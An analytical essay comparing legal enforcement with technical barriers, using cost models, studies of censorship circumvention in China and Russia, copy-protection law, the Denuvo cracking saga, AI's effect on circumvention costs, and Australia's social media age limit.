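A court can order a wrongdoer to compensate the victim. If a barrier stops the act, there is no victim to compensate, but people still need a remedy when the barrier fails to stop a violation or causes them a loss by blocking them by mistake. Compensation also gives victims a reason to provide evidence. Shavell asks how often victims of car accidents would report them and testify if the state kept the money.

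He does not think compensation should decide which method a government chooses, because people can buy insurance and the state can insure those who don't. That is reasonable for a damaged car but less convincing for losses that nobody thought to insure against. An insurance payment also does not establish who was at fault.

Courts can also accept an excuse. A driver who broke the speed limit to get an injured passenger to hospital can explain this to a judge, who may reduce the penalty or impose none. A speed limiter would have had to recognise the emergency while the car was moving. Contract law allows similar flexibility even without an emergency, since a seller who finds that delivery would be ruinously expensive can refuse and pay damages. Shavell argues that this option benefits both sides, because a seller without it would charge a higher price from the start.

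Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, studied activities that are costly to undo but whose effects on other people become clear only once they are under way. For example, after two companies merge, a competition authority can see whether prices rose, but by then the companies may have closed factories and combined their staff. Depending on the circumstances, the authority may do better to keep the power to review the merger again, or to promise at the start that it won't.

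The drawback of waiting for the facts is that some harm can't be undone. A court may correctly determine why a crane dropped its load, but it can't bring back the person the load killed.

### Adding up the costs

Becker treats the loss from crime as a sum of three parts: the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Splitting the middle part in two gives a formula for ex-post enforcement, and a similar one will serve for code:

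- Cost of law = harm from undeterred breaches + detection + trials + punishment
- Cost of code = building and running it + wrongful blocks + harm from breaches that get through

In an invented example, a city bans rental electric scooters from a crowded pedestrian square. It can require the rental company to program the scooters to cut out inside the square, or it can send wardens to fine the riders. Each ride across the square does £10 of harm on average, mostly through a small risk of serious injury, after subtracting the value of the time the rider saves. The software sometimes gets a scooter's position wrong and stops it on a neighbouring street where riding is legal, which costs the rider £2 in lost time.

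| Code: the motor cuts out | Cost per year | Law: wardens and fines | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running the system | £60,000 | Undeterred breaches (10,000 × £10) | £100,000 |
| Wrongful blocks (20,000 × £2) | £40,000 | Detection | £70,000 |
| Breaches that get through (2,000 × £10) | £20,000 | Trials | £20,000 |
| | | Punishment | £10,000 |
| **Total** | **£120,000** | **Total** | **£200,000** |

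A fine costs society little because it moves money from the rider to the city, and only the work of collecting it uses up resources. Prison would cost much more, because the prisoner would lose earnings and freedom and taxpayers would pay for the building and the guards.

A fair comparison needs a well-run version of each method. If spending another £20,000 on wardens prevented 3,000 more breaches, the city would avoid £30,000 in harm and the total for the law would fall to £190,000. At some point, further patrols would cost more than the harm they prevented, which is why Becker asks "how many offenses should be permitted". The table also leaves out fines imposed on the wrong rider, which should be counted against the law, just as wrongful blocks should be counted against code.

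The number of scooters also matters, because the city or the company has to pay for most of the system however few people ride. If there were a tenth as many scooters, and every cost except building and running the system fell to a tenth, code would cost £66,000 a year and the law £20,000. Code tends to suit acts that people perform very often, although more acts also lead to more wrongful blocks.

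The totals do not show how the burden is divided. If the city requires the cut-out, the company pays to build it and lawful riders lose time. If the city relies on the law, taxpayers fund the wardens and pedestrians suffer more harm. A government that looks only at its own budget may therefore choose code even where the total cost is higher.

At the original scale, changing one number can reverse the ranking. Suppose riders learn to block the signal a scooter uses to find its location, and 12,000 rides a year break the rule instead of 2,000. The harm from those breaches rises from £20,000 to £120,000, so code now costs £220,000, compared with £200,000 for the law. The two methods cost the same at 10,000 breaches. Whether breaches stay below that number depends on how much skill it takes to block the signal.

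## Who can get around a rule built into code?

A city can fine any scooter rider it catches, but software that cuts the motor works only on riders who can't block the scooter's location signal. De Filippi and Hassan claim that experts may find workarounds to such barriers but that most people have "no choice" but to comply. Lessig assumed much the same in his remark about supermen and hackers. Under law, by contrast, everyone can decide whether to obey. De Filippi and Hassan describe the majority as people without "specific knowledge or resources", which complicates the division between experts and everyone else, because someone who can't build a workaround may have the resources to buy one.

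### A thousand people and one barrier

Suppose 1,000 people could each gain 50 by breaking a rule, with a 2 percent chance of a punishment as bad as losing 1,000. The expected penalty is 20, so each person would gain 30 on average by breaking the rule. Unless moral restraint stops some of them, all 1,000 will break it.

Now a software company adds a barrier. Twenty of the people are experts who can get past it with time and effort they value at 10. For the other 980, learning how or hiring someone would cost 500.

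| | Net gain under law alone | Net gain under law and barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 20 experts | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 20 − 10 = 20 |
| Each of 980 others | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 20 − 500 = −470 |
| **Number who break the rule** | **1,000** | **20** |

To deter everyone by law alone, the state would have to raise the chance of punishment above 5 percent or make the punishment more than two and a half times as heavy.

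The 980 can still break the rule, but doing so now costs them far more than it is worth to them. Someone who stood to gain 600 would pay the 500 and go ahead. Anyone who found a workaround for less than 30 would use it, so the result depends on how many people can find one at that price. That number can be larger than the word "expert" suggests. *Digital Rights Management and the Process of Fair Use* (Armstrong, 2006) cites the computer scientist Edward Felten, who told a United States Senate committee in 2002 that copy protection on ordinary computers could not be made strong enough to resist a moderately skilled person making a moderate effort.

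Like the lock on the bicycle, the barrier also helps the law deter people who can get past it. A chance of punishment just above 4 percent would now stop the experts, and the police have only 20 people to look for instead of 1,000. But people who can get past a barrier may also be good at hiding. An expert who halved the chance of punishment to 1 percent would save 10, the full cost of the workaround.

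### Free access for students in Beijing

The best evidence on who gets past a barrier comes from internet censorship. China blocks many foreign websites with a filtering system called the Great Firewall. Users can get around it with tools such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere.

For an experiment that began in late 2015, Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing and gave a tool for getting past the firewall to students who did not already have one. The 331 participants who were already using such a tool came from richer and politically better-connected families than the rest. They made up 22.0 percent of the participants at one of China's top universities but only 3.4 percent at the second, which ranked slightly lower. Political pressure cut short recruitment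 at the second university, so its figure may not represent the whole student body.

Chen and Yang kept the existing users as a comparison group and randomly divided the other 1,476 students into four groups:

- 185 received nothing.
- 328 received encouragement to read foreign news, but no tool.
- 313 received free access to the uncensored internet.
- 650 received both free access and encouragement.

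Free access was an 18-month subscription to a service that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement lasted four months. It began with newsletters about foreign news sites, followed by quizzes that paid students $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

Only 55 percent of the students who received access to the censorship-circumvention tool without encouragement activated it, despite repeated reminders. Among students who received a free account with a Chinese video-streaming service, 86 percent activated it within a week. About 27 percent of the students who activated the circumvention tool then used it little, so roughly 40 percent of the original group became active users. Fewer than 5 percent of those active users regularly read foreign news.

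These students could get past the firewall at almost no cost, yet nearly half stayed behind it. De Filippi and Hassan's claim that most people have "no choice" can't explain this. Under the model, the students who stayed must have expected to gain very little by getting past it. So when few people get around a barrier, that is poor evidence that it is hard to pass, because they may not want to.

Students' expectations could change with encouragement, which raised activation by 14 percentage points. During the quizzes, students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site, and they kept reading it after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ran out, about 23 percent of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid to renew it at a discount. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored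 news. They doubt that fear had kept students away, because a payment of $2.50 would hardly have overcome it.

The participants were young, highly educated and probably better with computers than most people in China. The researchers also gave them a working tool, so the experiment measures how many people want to get past a barrier when doing so is easy, not how many could have found a way by themselves.

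### Censorship as a tax

Roberts (2018), in *Censored*, argues that censorship can be very effective even when it is easy to get around. China's firewall works like a tax on information because getting around it takes time and money and is inconvenient. Most people use an easier alternative instead, such as a Chinese website that does much the same job.

*Censored* includes a 2015 survey of urban residents in China. Sixty percent of respondents had used the internet. Of those users, 52 percent, or about 31 percent of all respondents, knew about the firewall and that there were ways around it. Only 5 percent of all respondents had ever got past it.

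Roberts found that fear was rarely why the others had not done so. Many said they had no reason to, did not know how, or thought it was too much trouble. Of these reasons, only not knowing how fits De Filippi and Hassan's account of people who lack the necessary knowledge.

*Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts, 2017) calls China's firewall a "regressive tax" because people with more money and education can get around it more easily. Survey respondents who get past it tend to be richer, better educated and younger. They are also more likely to have travelled abroad, work for a foreign company and take an interest in international politics. But someone who reads English and works for a foreign company also has more use for foreign websites, so the survey can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of demand.

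Demand for ways around a barrier can rise suddenly. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which many people in mainland China were using. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block gave these users a reason to learn how to get past the firewall, and that they could then also reach sites that had been blocked for years. Roberts believes they downloaded millions of VPNs. In the model, if the gain from breaking the rule jumped from 50 to 600, the 980 ordinary people would each come out 80 ahead by paying the 500, so the barrier would stop nobody.

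More recent estimates for China vary widely. Batke and Edelson report in *IV. Evading the Locknet* that about 30 percent of internet users had such tools according to estimates from 2015 and 2018, but only about 3 percent did according to one from 2022. They think the share has probably stayed well below 10 percent since, and warn that many of these figures come from small samples, online surveys, or sources that do not explain their methods. The 30 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Roberts's survey, in which only about 8 percent of internet users had ever got past the firewall.

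However, a fall after 2017 is plausible because the government began a crackdown on VPNs that year. Lantern, a foreign service for getting around censorship, had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and under half a million two years later.

The crackdown has also helped create a black market. Batke and Edelson describe sellers who charge between $2 and $26 a month and help customers with the setup. Some sell a box that the buyer connects to the home Wi-Fi to watch foreign television, and the buyer may not realise that it gets around censorship. These customers need only a little money and a seller they can trust, and no technical knowledge.

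### When workarounds become ordinary

Russia has blocked many foreign sites too, but far more people there seem to get past the blocks. In Levada Center's *Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN* (2025), about a quarter of Russian adults said they used a VPN, as did half of 18- to 24-year-olds. Levada Center interviewed 1,615 people in their homes, and some may have been reluctant to admit using one. According to ExtremeScan, the share of Russian internet users with a VPN rose from 27 percent in September 2025 to 36 percent in March 2026.

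VPNs were once a niche product, but people with little technical skill can now install them, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Many users now switch one on before they go online, and Instagram and YouTube remain among the most popular sites in the country after years of blocking. The analysis attributes the spread of VPNs to the blocking itself, since each newly blocked site gave more people a reason to learn how to use one.

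One likely reason for the difference from China is that Russians were already using these sites when the government blocked them, as Chinese Instagram users were in 2014. But most people in China had grown used to domestic alternatives. Someone whose friends are all on WeChat, the dominant Chinese messaging app, gains little from reaching a foreign one. Batke and Edelson cite a user who set up a family chat on the foreign app Signal, but the parents saw no point in switching.

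Whether only experts can get around a barrier depends on what other people want from behind it and whether someone will sell them a way around it. The youngest adults in Russia were twice as likely to use a VPN as the population as a whole, which is a problem for any barrier aimed at young people, such as an age check.

### Law has its own experts

People who can't get around a rule may reasonably ask why they should comply when others can avoid it. But skill and money also help people escape ordinary laws. In *When Code Isn't Law*, Wu (2003) compares programmers who write software to avoid a law with tax lawyers, and puts both in a long tradition that includes bank robbers' masks, bribes and expensive defence lawyers.

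Wu's arithmetic for speeding closely resembles the model of the barrier. A driver gains $50 by going 80 miles an hour in a 55 zone. With a 20 percent chance of a $500 fine, the expected penalty is $100, so the driver obeys. But a $40 radar detector that removes all risk of a fine would leave the driver $10 ahead. A driver who can afford the detector can therefore get around the speed limit, much as an expert can get around a technical barrier.

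Wu borrows the word "avoision" from the legal scholar Leo Katz for conduct that defeats the purpose of a law while staying within its wording. A taxpayer who can't deduct a gift to her son might arrange a complicated loan that has the same effect. People on ordinary wages rarely have enough money to make such a scheme worthwhile.

A fine is also less of a burden on the rich. The minimum British speeding fine of £100 is more than a day's pay for some drivers, while others earn it in minutes and can treat it as a fee for speeding. Penalty points partly correct this, because rich and poor drivers alike can lose the right to drive. But a rich driver can still hire a lawyer to contest the points, or a chauffeur if banned from driving.

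De Filippi and Hassan are right that law leaves everyone able to break a rule, but doing so is much harder on some people than on others. Technical barriers favour people with skill rather than money, but where workarounds are sold, they favour people with money too.

### Who pays when an expert gets through?

Whether the experts' advantage is unfair depends partly on who is harmed by it. Wu's main example is file-sharing software, which let people copy songs from one another's computers without paying. Musicians still had a reason to record because most listeners kept buying music, so file-sharers benefited from other people's compliance. They were also fairly privileged. In 1998, 63.2 percent of Americans with a college education owned a computer, compared with 6.8 percent of those who had never attended high school.

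File-sharers were avoiding a law and did not necessarily have to get past a technical barrier. But the argument applies equally to someone who strips the copy protection from a film that others have paid for.

Wu also sees a possible benefit for people with little political influence. Suppose a campaign to repeal a speed limit would cost $100,000. If 100,000 drivers shared the cost, each would pay only $1, but every driver would prefer to let the others pay, so the campaign may never start. A driver who buys a radar detector benefits without having to organise anyone. Software can likewise help scattered individuals escape a law they could never have persuaded a legislature to change. Wu leaves open whether such groups or already privileged computer users will gain more.

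In *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet*, Wu (2017) distinguishes people who merely avoid burdens that others carry from those whose challenge leads the public to reconsider an outdated law. Wu considers the first kind of avoidance little better than tax evasion. An expert who gets past a barrier and tells nobody is unlikely to start a public debate about the law.

If a rule is good, people who can't break it have only a weak complaint that experts can. Someone who can't copy films illegally has lost nothing they were entitled to, and the natural way to fix the unfairness is to stop the experts too.

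People have a much stronger ground for complaint when code blocks something lawful. American copyright law allows "fair use", which is some copying without the owner's permission, for example for criticism or teaching. Armstrong notes that DRM may prevent such copying, and that although sophisticated users may be able to bypass it, doing so may itself be illegal. Suppose the 1,000 people in the model all want to make a lawful copy worth 50 to them. Leaving aside any penalty for the bypass, the 20 experts each keep a benefit of 40 after subtracting 10 for the bypass. The other 980 each lose a benefit of 50, or 49,000 in total.

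### When is it enough to stop most people?

People often reply that a barrier doesn't have to stop everyone. If each breach in the model does harm of 60, the barrier cuts the total harm from 60,000 to 1,200, and removing the last 1,200 might not be worth it. This reply is convincing where many people each do a little harm, such as by copying a film for their own use or riding a scooter across a square.

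Censorship can work even when some people get around it. Roberts argues that the firewall separates a sceptical, well-informed minority from the wider public, whose support that minority would need to gain more political influence. A small minority is also easier for the government to watch and threaten.

Chen and Yang measured how far information spread from students who got past the firewall. If a student read foreign news and knew about a politically sensitive event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In the researchers' simulation, that was too little to inform the whole student population, even if many more students received free access. But if every student also received encouragement, enough would seek out sensitive news that all the students would learn of it. A barrier that depends on people's lack of interest can fail when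 they become interested, which may happen during a crisis, when a censor most needs control.

Stopping most people is also not enough when the few who get through do most of the damage. Suppose that 990 people would each do 10 units of harm by breaking into other people's accounts out of curiosity, while 10 professional thieves would each do 10,000. A barrier that stopped everyone except the thieves would prevent 99 percent of the break-ins but only 9,900 of the 109,900 units of harm, or 9 percent. Professionals are likely to be the ones who get through, because they have the skill and stand to gain enough to justify the expense.

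For some acts, even one success is too many. An intruder who takes over the controls of a nuclear power station could do so much harm that the operator can take little comfort from having blocked thousands of other attempts. A hospital can't make patients' records private again after one intruder has published them. Similarly, once one person has released an unprotected copy of a film, other people can watch it without getting past the barrier.

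## How does one expert's workaround reach everyone else?

People sometimes use the name "smart cow problem" for cases like the unprotected film, where one person's workaround lets everyone else through. The name comes from a saying that only one cow has to be clever enough to open the gate, because the rest of the herd can follow it out.

An expert can share the result of a breach, such as the unprotected film, or a software tool that repeats the expert's work for anyone who runs it. Some breaches leave no result to share. One rider's trip across the pedestrian square doesn't help anyone else ride there, so a workaround for the scooters can spread only as a tool or as instructions.

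### Three assumptions about copying

In 2002 Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, explained why they expected every copy-protection system to leak. All four worked for Microsoft, which made such systems itself. By "darknet" they meant everything people use to share digital works, from file-sharing programs to discs copied for friends. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

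1. Some users will have any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

The first assumption holds if a few experts can defeat the protection, or if somebody leaks the work before the publisher protects it. If the other two assumptions also hold, one copy is enough to supply everyone else. Suppose that everyone who has a film gives a copy to one new person each day. The number of copies doubles daily, so a single copy becomes 1,024 after ten days and more than a million after twenty. If people shared it once a week instead, there would be only about 4,000 copies after twelve weeks.

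Until the mid-1990s, passing on a copy took days or weeks because people gave cassettes and floppy disks to friends or sent them by post, and they had no good way to search a stranger's collection. The internet removed both limits. Biddle and colleagues concluded that the details of a protection system may matter less than how quickly people can find and share copies. Even sophisticated protection would be useless if a copy reached every interested person instantly, while weak protection would work well if people shared only within isolated groups of friends, because each group would need its own expert.

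The argument covers works that a publisher sells to thousands or millions of strangers. Biddle and colleagues left out military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold in the first place.

They also described a system as "break once, break everywhere" if what an expert learns from one device works on all the others. Their main example was the DVD scheme, because the program that defeated it spread across websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts. A maker can reduce the danger by giving each device different secrets. This would help considerably with scooters, because someone who stole one scooter's secrets could cheat with only that scooter. It helps much less with films, because one broken player is enough to release an unprotected copy.

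### Is copy protection like a speed bump?

Doctorow said in *Microsoft Research DRM talk* that he didn't need to be a cracker to get around DRM, because he could use a search engine to find a copy that someone cleverer had already unlocked. He was responding to defenders of DRM, who often say that it only has to stop ordinary people, as a speed bump does. He called this a fallacy. The comparison fails because a speed bump slows each driver separately, so a driver who crosses it comfortably in an off-road vehicle doesn't help the car behind.

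Doctorow, a writer and digital-rights campaigner, also objected that if skilled people and anyone who can search the web get past the barrier, it stops only the least skilled, who are often doing something harmless. He described a mother who tried to copy her *Toy Story* DVD onto videotape so that her children wouldn't ruin the disc. A copy-protection signal spoiled the tape, and she didn't know that a gadget costing about $10 would have solved the problem. Doctorow expected her to discover file-sharing eventually and download the next film instead of buying it.

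### Sudden failure and slow repair

Software is also easier to test for loopholes than law. As Grimmelmann points out, a person who finds a loophole in a statute may wait years to learn whether it works, and a judge may still make an exception to close it. Someone who tries a way around a program learns the result at once, and a failed attempt wastes a few milliseconds. Attackers can also automate their attempts. The Blaster worm, a malicious program released in 2003, tried the same attack on randomly chosen computers and may have infected more than a million.

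A user who finds a single hole in a DRM system can extract a song through it and never has to use the system again. The system's users all stand to gain if it fails, so they have a reason to help one another defeat it. Grimmelmann contrasts this with an online auction, where the buyer and the seller each watch for cheating by the other, so somebody usually wants the software to work.

Courts have people whose job is to notice when something has gone wrong. If a taxpayer wins with an absurd reading of the law, the opposing lawyers can appeal and the legislature can amend the statute. A program has no one in that role, so after someone gets around it, it keeps running unchanged until its maker notices the failure, finds the cause and releases a repair. Until then, anyone with a tool that automates the workaround can get through, so a barrier may go from stopping almost everyone to stopping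 almost no one within a day.

### What a shared tool does to the model

In the earlier example, 1,000 people could each gain 50 by breaking a rule and faced an expected penalty of 20. The barrier stopped the 980 ordinary people because a workaround would have taken them effort worth 500. Now one of the 20 experts publishes a tool that anyone can find and install with effort worth 15.

| Situation | Cost of a workaround for the 980 | Cost plus expected penalty | Who breaks the rule |
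|---|---|---|---|
| No shared tool | 500 | 520 | 20 experts |
| Shared tool | 15 | 35 | All 1,000 |
| Tool driven underground | 40 | 60 | 20 experts |

With the tool, each ordinary person spends 35 to gain 50, so all of them go ahead. If each breach does harm of 60, total harm rises from 1,200 to 60,000, what it was before anyone built the barrier.

The state could try to deter the users directly, but it would have to raise the chance of punishment from 2 percent to more than 3.5 percent for each of 1,000 people. Alternatively, it could go after the one person who supplies the tool. Suppose that websites remove the tool, and people must now spend effort worth 40 to find a copy they trust. Adding the penalty brings the total to 60, and the 980 give up.

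In this example, the state only has to raise the cost of getting the tool by more than 15; it does not have to destroy every copy. But people who expect to gain more than 60 will still look for it, and the experts never needed it.

### Laws against supplying the tools

Grimmelmann explains anti-circumvention law in much the same way. This law punishes people who break a technical protection or supply the means to do so. Most people can't analyse a protected program themselves, so they can defeat it in large numbers only if someone gives them a tool, and legislators can try to cut off the supply of tools. Grimmelmann calls the American version an "open admission" that software can't prevent circumvention on its own.

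That version is section 1201 of the United States copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It contains three bans:

- Nobody may break a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film.
- Nobody may supply tools or services for breaking access controls.
- Nobody may supply tools or services for breaking measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as a limit on copying.

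Two of the three bans in Section 1201 apply to suppliers. The section does not forbid an individual to break a measure that only limits copying, although making the copy may infringe copyright. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for circumvention. Someone who breaks the law wilfully and for financial gain risks up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence. A person who gives a tool away is more likely to face a civil lawsuit.

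The law has worked better against services than against files. Napster, an early music-sharing service, kept a central index of its users' songs. After record companies won court orders against it, the index shrank and users left. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, film studios won an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting or linking to a program that decrypted DVDs. But people around the world already had copies, which worked without a company to keep them running.

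Section 1201 also has some permanent exemptions, including limited ones for security testing, encryption research and making compatible programs. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant others to people whose lawful uses the ban would obstruct. In 2024, for example, the Librarian allowed people to break digital locks to repair food-preparation equipment, such as ice-cream machines, in shops and restaurants.

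These temporary exemptions cover breaking the lock but not supplying the tool. A café owner may therefore have a legal right to unlock the ice-cream machine even though nobody can legally sell her a program that does it. In the model, the 20 experts can use such an exemption, but the 980 others mostly can't.

Critics object that the law also deters security research. Doctorow argues that engineers find flaws in a security system by publishing how it works and letting others attack it, which is risky if publishing can lead to a lawsuit. When the computer scientist Edward Felten planned to present a paper on the weaknesses of a music-protection scheme, the recording industry threatened to sue him, though it later backed down. The FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov after he gave a talk in Las Vegas about flaws in Adobe's e-book protection, and Doctorow says Sklyarov spent 30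 days in jail.

Companies have also tried to use the law against competitors. A printer maker sued over replacement toner cartridges, and a maker of garage-door openers sued over a rival's remote control. Appeals courts ruled against both, but the rivals first had to pay to defend themselves.

Seltzer points to a less visible harm in the products that nobody builds. Music CDs carry no encryption, so small companies and hobbyists could develop portable players and home music systems without asking the record industry. Films went straight from videotape to encrypted discs, and anyone who wanted to build a new kind of DVD player needed a licence. Seltzer argues that even people who never modify a device lose out, because tinkerers tend to share their improvements and companies turn some of these into products. The comparison is suggestive, but films also differed from music in file size and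 in how people used them.

### Does delaying a workaround pay?

Video games provide the best evidence on what a barrier achieves before a workaround spreads. Denuvo, an Austrian company, sells software that makes it hard to run an unauthorised copy of a PC game. Publishers have used it since 2014. Crackers, the people who defeat such protection, have taken anywhere from less than a day to months to crack a game.

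William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. A simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games could mislead. If crackers chose the most popular games first, for instance, cracked games might outsell the rest even though piracy was reducing their sales.

But Volckmann found nothing that predicted how soon a game would be cracked. Neither price nor user ratings made a difference, according to heise online's *Games*. He therefore treated the timing as random. "I exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked," TweakTown quotes him as writing. If the timing is random, games cracked in their first week should otherwise sell about as well as games cracked in their tenth, so a gap in revenue shows the effect of piracy. He estimated sales from user reviews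 and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

| When crackers defeat the protection | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| In the first week | About 20% |
| After six weeks | About 5% |
| After twelve weeks | Close to zero |

A game that would otherwise earn £10 million would lose about £2 million if it were cracked in the first week and about £500,000 if it were cracked after six weeks. The loss shrinks because games earn most of their money soon after release. According to TechSpot, Volckmann calculated that Denuvo protected about 15 percent of average revenue across the whole sample.

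The estimates depend on the timing being random, but crackers may have had preferences that price and ratings don't capture. Reviews and player counts are imperfect substitutes for sales figures. The publishers of all 86 games chose to pay for Denuvo, presumably because they expected piracy, so a typical game might lose less.

Even so, the results partly undercut Doctorow's argument. One cracker can end up serving everyone, as he says, but a publisher can earn a good deal before the crack is finished. Volckmann concluded from the results that publishers have little reason to keep the protection for more than three months. Many players dislike Denuvo because they blame it for slowing games down, which the company denies. Some publishers remove it after the first months.

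### The shared bypass of 2026

Between 2020 and 2025, Denuvo's game protection was close to being a barrier that only experts could pass. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, apparently only two crackers were actively working on it in those years, one after the other, and most protected games remained uncracked.

In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a different kind of workaround on one game and published documentation for it. Other groups applied it to more games, and by spring 2026 they had made *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* available to pirates within hours of release. The method left Denuvo's protection in the game and deceived it, so each player had to run the workaround on their own computer.

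A year earlier, a publisher could reasonably have expected its game's protection to last the first twelve weeks. If Volckmann's figures still applied, a bypass on the first day would cost the publisher about a fifth of the game's revenue. The loss may have been smaller, because the bypass was inconvenient and exposed the player's computer to attack. Volckmann's data also end well before the bypass appeared, so his figures may no longer apply.

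Irdeto promised a stronger version. TechSpot reported that one later game took a few days to crack instead of a few hours, still far short of twelve weeks.

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo then sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38, who had been defeating its protection by the older and slower method. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, explains that Denuvo could not sue for copyright infringement because it doesn't own the 26 games named in the complaint. It sued under Section 1201 instead, which allows anyone harmed by a violation to bring a case.

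The lawsuit's first visible effect was on people it had not named. Within two weeks, DenuvOwO, the best-known group releasing the new bypass, had reportedly disbanded. Its releases had covered more than 60 games, according to Sobiraj (2026) in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*. Van der Sar writes in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* that one member reportedly mentioned the lawsuit as a concern, and that a large piracy forum removed its links to the group's releases. This resembles the last row of the model, in which ordinary users have to work harder to find the tool.

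But the group could not take back what it had published. Sobiraj mentions a forum user who suspected that every release contained the source code, which would let others continue the group's work without much difficulty. By then, another group had also learned to defeat Denuvo.

Voices38, the cracker whom Denuvo did sue, wrote on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal", and then released nothing for several weeks. Frank (2026), in *Denuvo gegen Voices38*, reports that the court approved nine requests for data in October, down from 46, and that voices38 responded with new releases. By late November, Denuvo had failed to identify the cracker from the information provided by Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, says that someone deleted one of the Steam accounts on the day the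 court approved the requests. Denuvo has asked for 90 more days, and wants to try email and internet providers, a private file-sharing site and cryptocurrency addresses.

### What slows a workaround down

The most reliable way to slow the spread of a workaround is to keep the check on the operator's own server, as email providers do. The operator can then fix a flaw once for everyone. This suits online multiplayer games, but a single-player game can run without a server, so a cracker who defeats its check can usually pass on a complete game. Relying on servers can also harm honest buyers, because a game that needs to contact them will stop working if the company switches them off.

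Makers can also change the protection faster than tools for breaking it can spread. Biddle and colleagues describe satellite television companies that changed their encryption keys every few seconds, so a stolen key was useless unless it reached other viewers almost immediately. Updates protect a film or game much less once it is released, because pirates can keep the old version. Hardware is the hardest to update. Biddle and colleagues expected crackers to defeat one proposed type of copy-control chip within days, though customers would expect to keep the device for years.

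Distrust also slows the spread of a workaround. People who download one run a stranger's program, which may damage their computer or steal their passwords. If users of the shared tool in the model had a 2 percent chance of an infection that cost them 800, their expected cost would rise by 16, from 35 to 51, and the 980 would not use it. The makers of the Denuvo bypass themselves warned users about the risk, and some well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry it until the developers made it less dangerous.

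Some sellers hide a mark in each copy of a film that identifies the buyer, so they can trace the first person who leaks it. The buyer can use the film freely but risks prosecution if that copy turns up online. This is ex-post enforcement, and it needs no barrier. Biddle and colleagues thought the mark might make people uneasy about sharing, but doubted it would be easy to use as evidence in court.

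Sellers can also give people less reason to use the workaround. Biddle and colleagues observed that buyers can do less with a protected song than with the free copy, so stronger protection may drive customers away. They advised companies to compete with piracy on price and convenience. In 2002, for example, few people would spend hours downloading a film they could rent for a few dollars.

### When AI supplies the skill

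Suing suppliers of workarounds, or making users distrust them, works only while ordinary people need a supplier. AI may reduce that need by helping people do the expert's work themselves.

Hobbyists, for example, now use AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games (the readable text that programmers write) from the finished programs. This used to take teams of volunteers years.

The task suits AI because a computer can automatically compare each attempt with the original game. Attacks on a barrier are similar because, as Grimmelmann noted, an attacker learns immediately whether an attempt has worked. An AI agent can use that result to correct itself and try again, thousands of times if necessary.

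Defeating Denuvo is harder than rebuilding an ordinary program, because Denuvo deliberately disguises the code it protects. In the spring of 2026 voices38 still described fully cracking a modern game as complex and slow. But Tom's Hardware says the work takes technical ability, patience and free time, and AI agents can cheaply supply at least the last two. Denuvo and other makers can also use AI to find and repair holes before a release, but an attacker needs only one hole that they missed.

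If AI cut the cost of making a workaround from 500 to 25 for 200 of the model's 980 ordinary people, each would face a total expected cost of 45, including the expected penalty of 20, for a gain of 50. The number of people breaking the rule would then rise from 20 to 220 without anyone sharing a tool.

Section 1201 would still forbid those 200 people to break an access control, but enforcing the ban would mean finding them one at a time. Its bans on suppliers would be of little use because each person would have made the tool at home. A general-purpose AI model has so many other uses that it would probably not count as a circumvention tool.

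## What happened when age checks were put in front of millions of children?

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to enforce a national minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The rule covers ten services: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Researchers have since asked children whether and how they kept their accounts. Most of those who kept them did not need an expert's help or a shared tool.

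### A duty on platforms, with no penalty for children

The law constrains children indirectly, by regulating companies. Each platform must take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. Platforms can choose their own technology as long as it is effective and proportionate, as Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*. They must close existing accounts, stop children from opening new ones and respond to attempts to get around the checks. When the rule took effect, a company that failed to do this risked a fine of up to A$49.5 million.

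Platforms are supposed to enforce the age limit in advance by refusing children accounts, and the state enforces that duty afterwards by taking platforms to court. Children who keep an account face no penalty, and neither do their parents, according to *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

The limit applies to accounts, not viewing. If a 13-year-old watches YouTube without logging in, nobody has broken the law, so a child who loses every account can still watch much the same videos.

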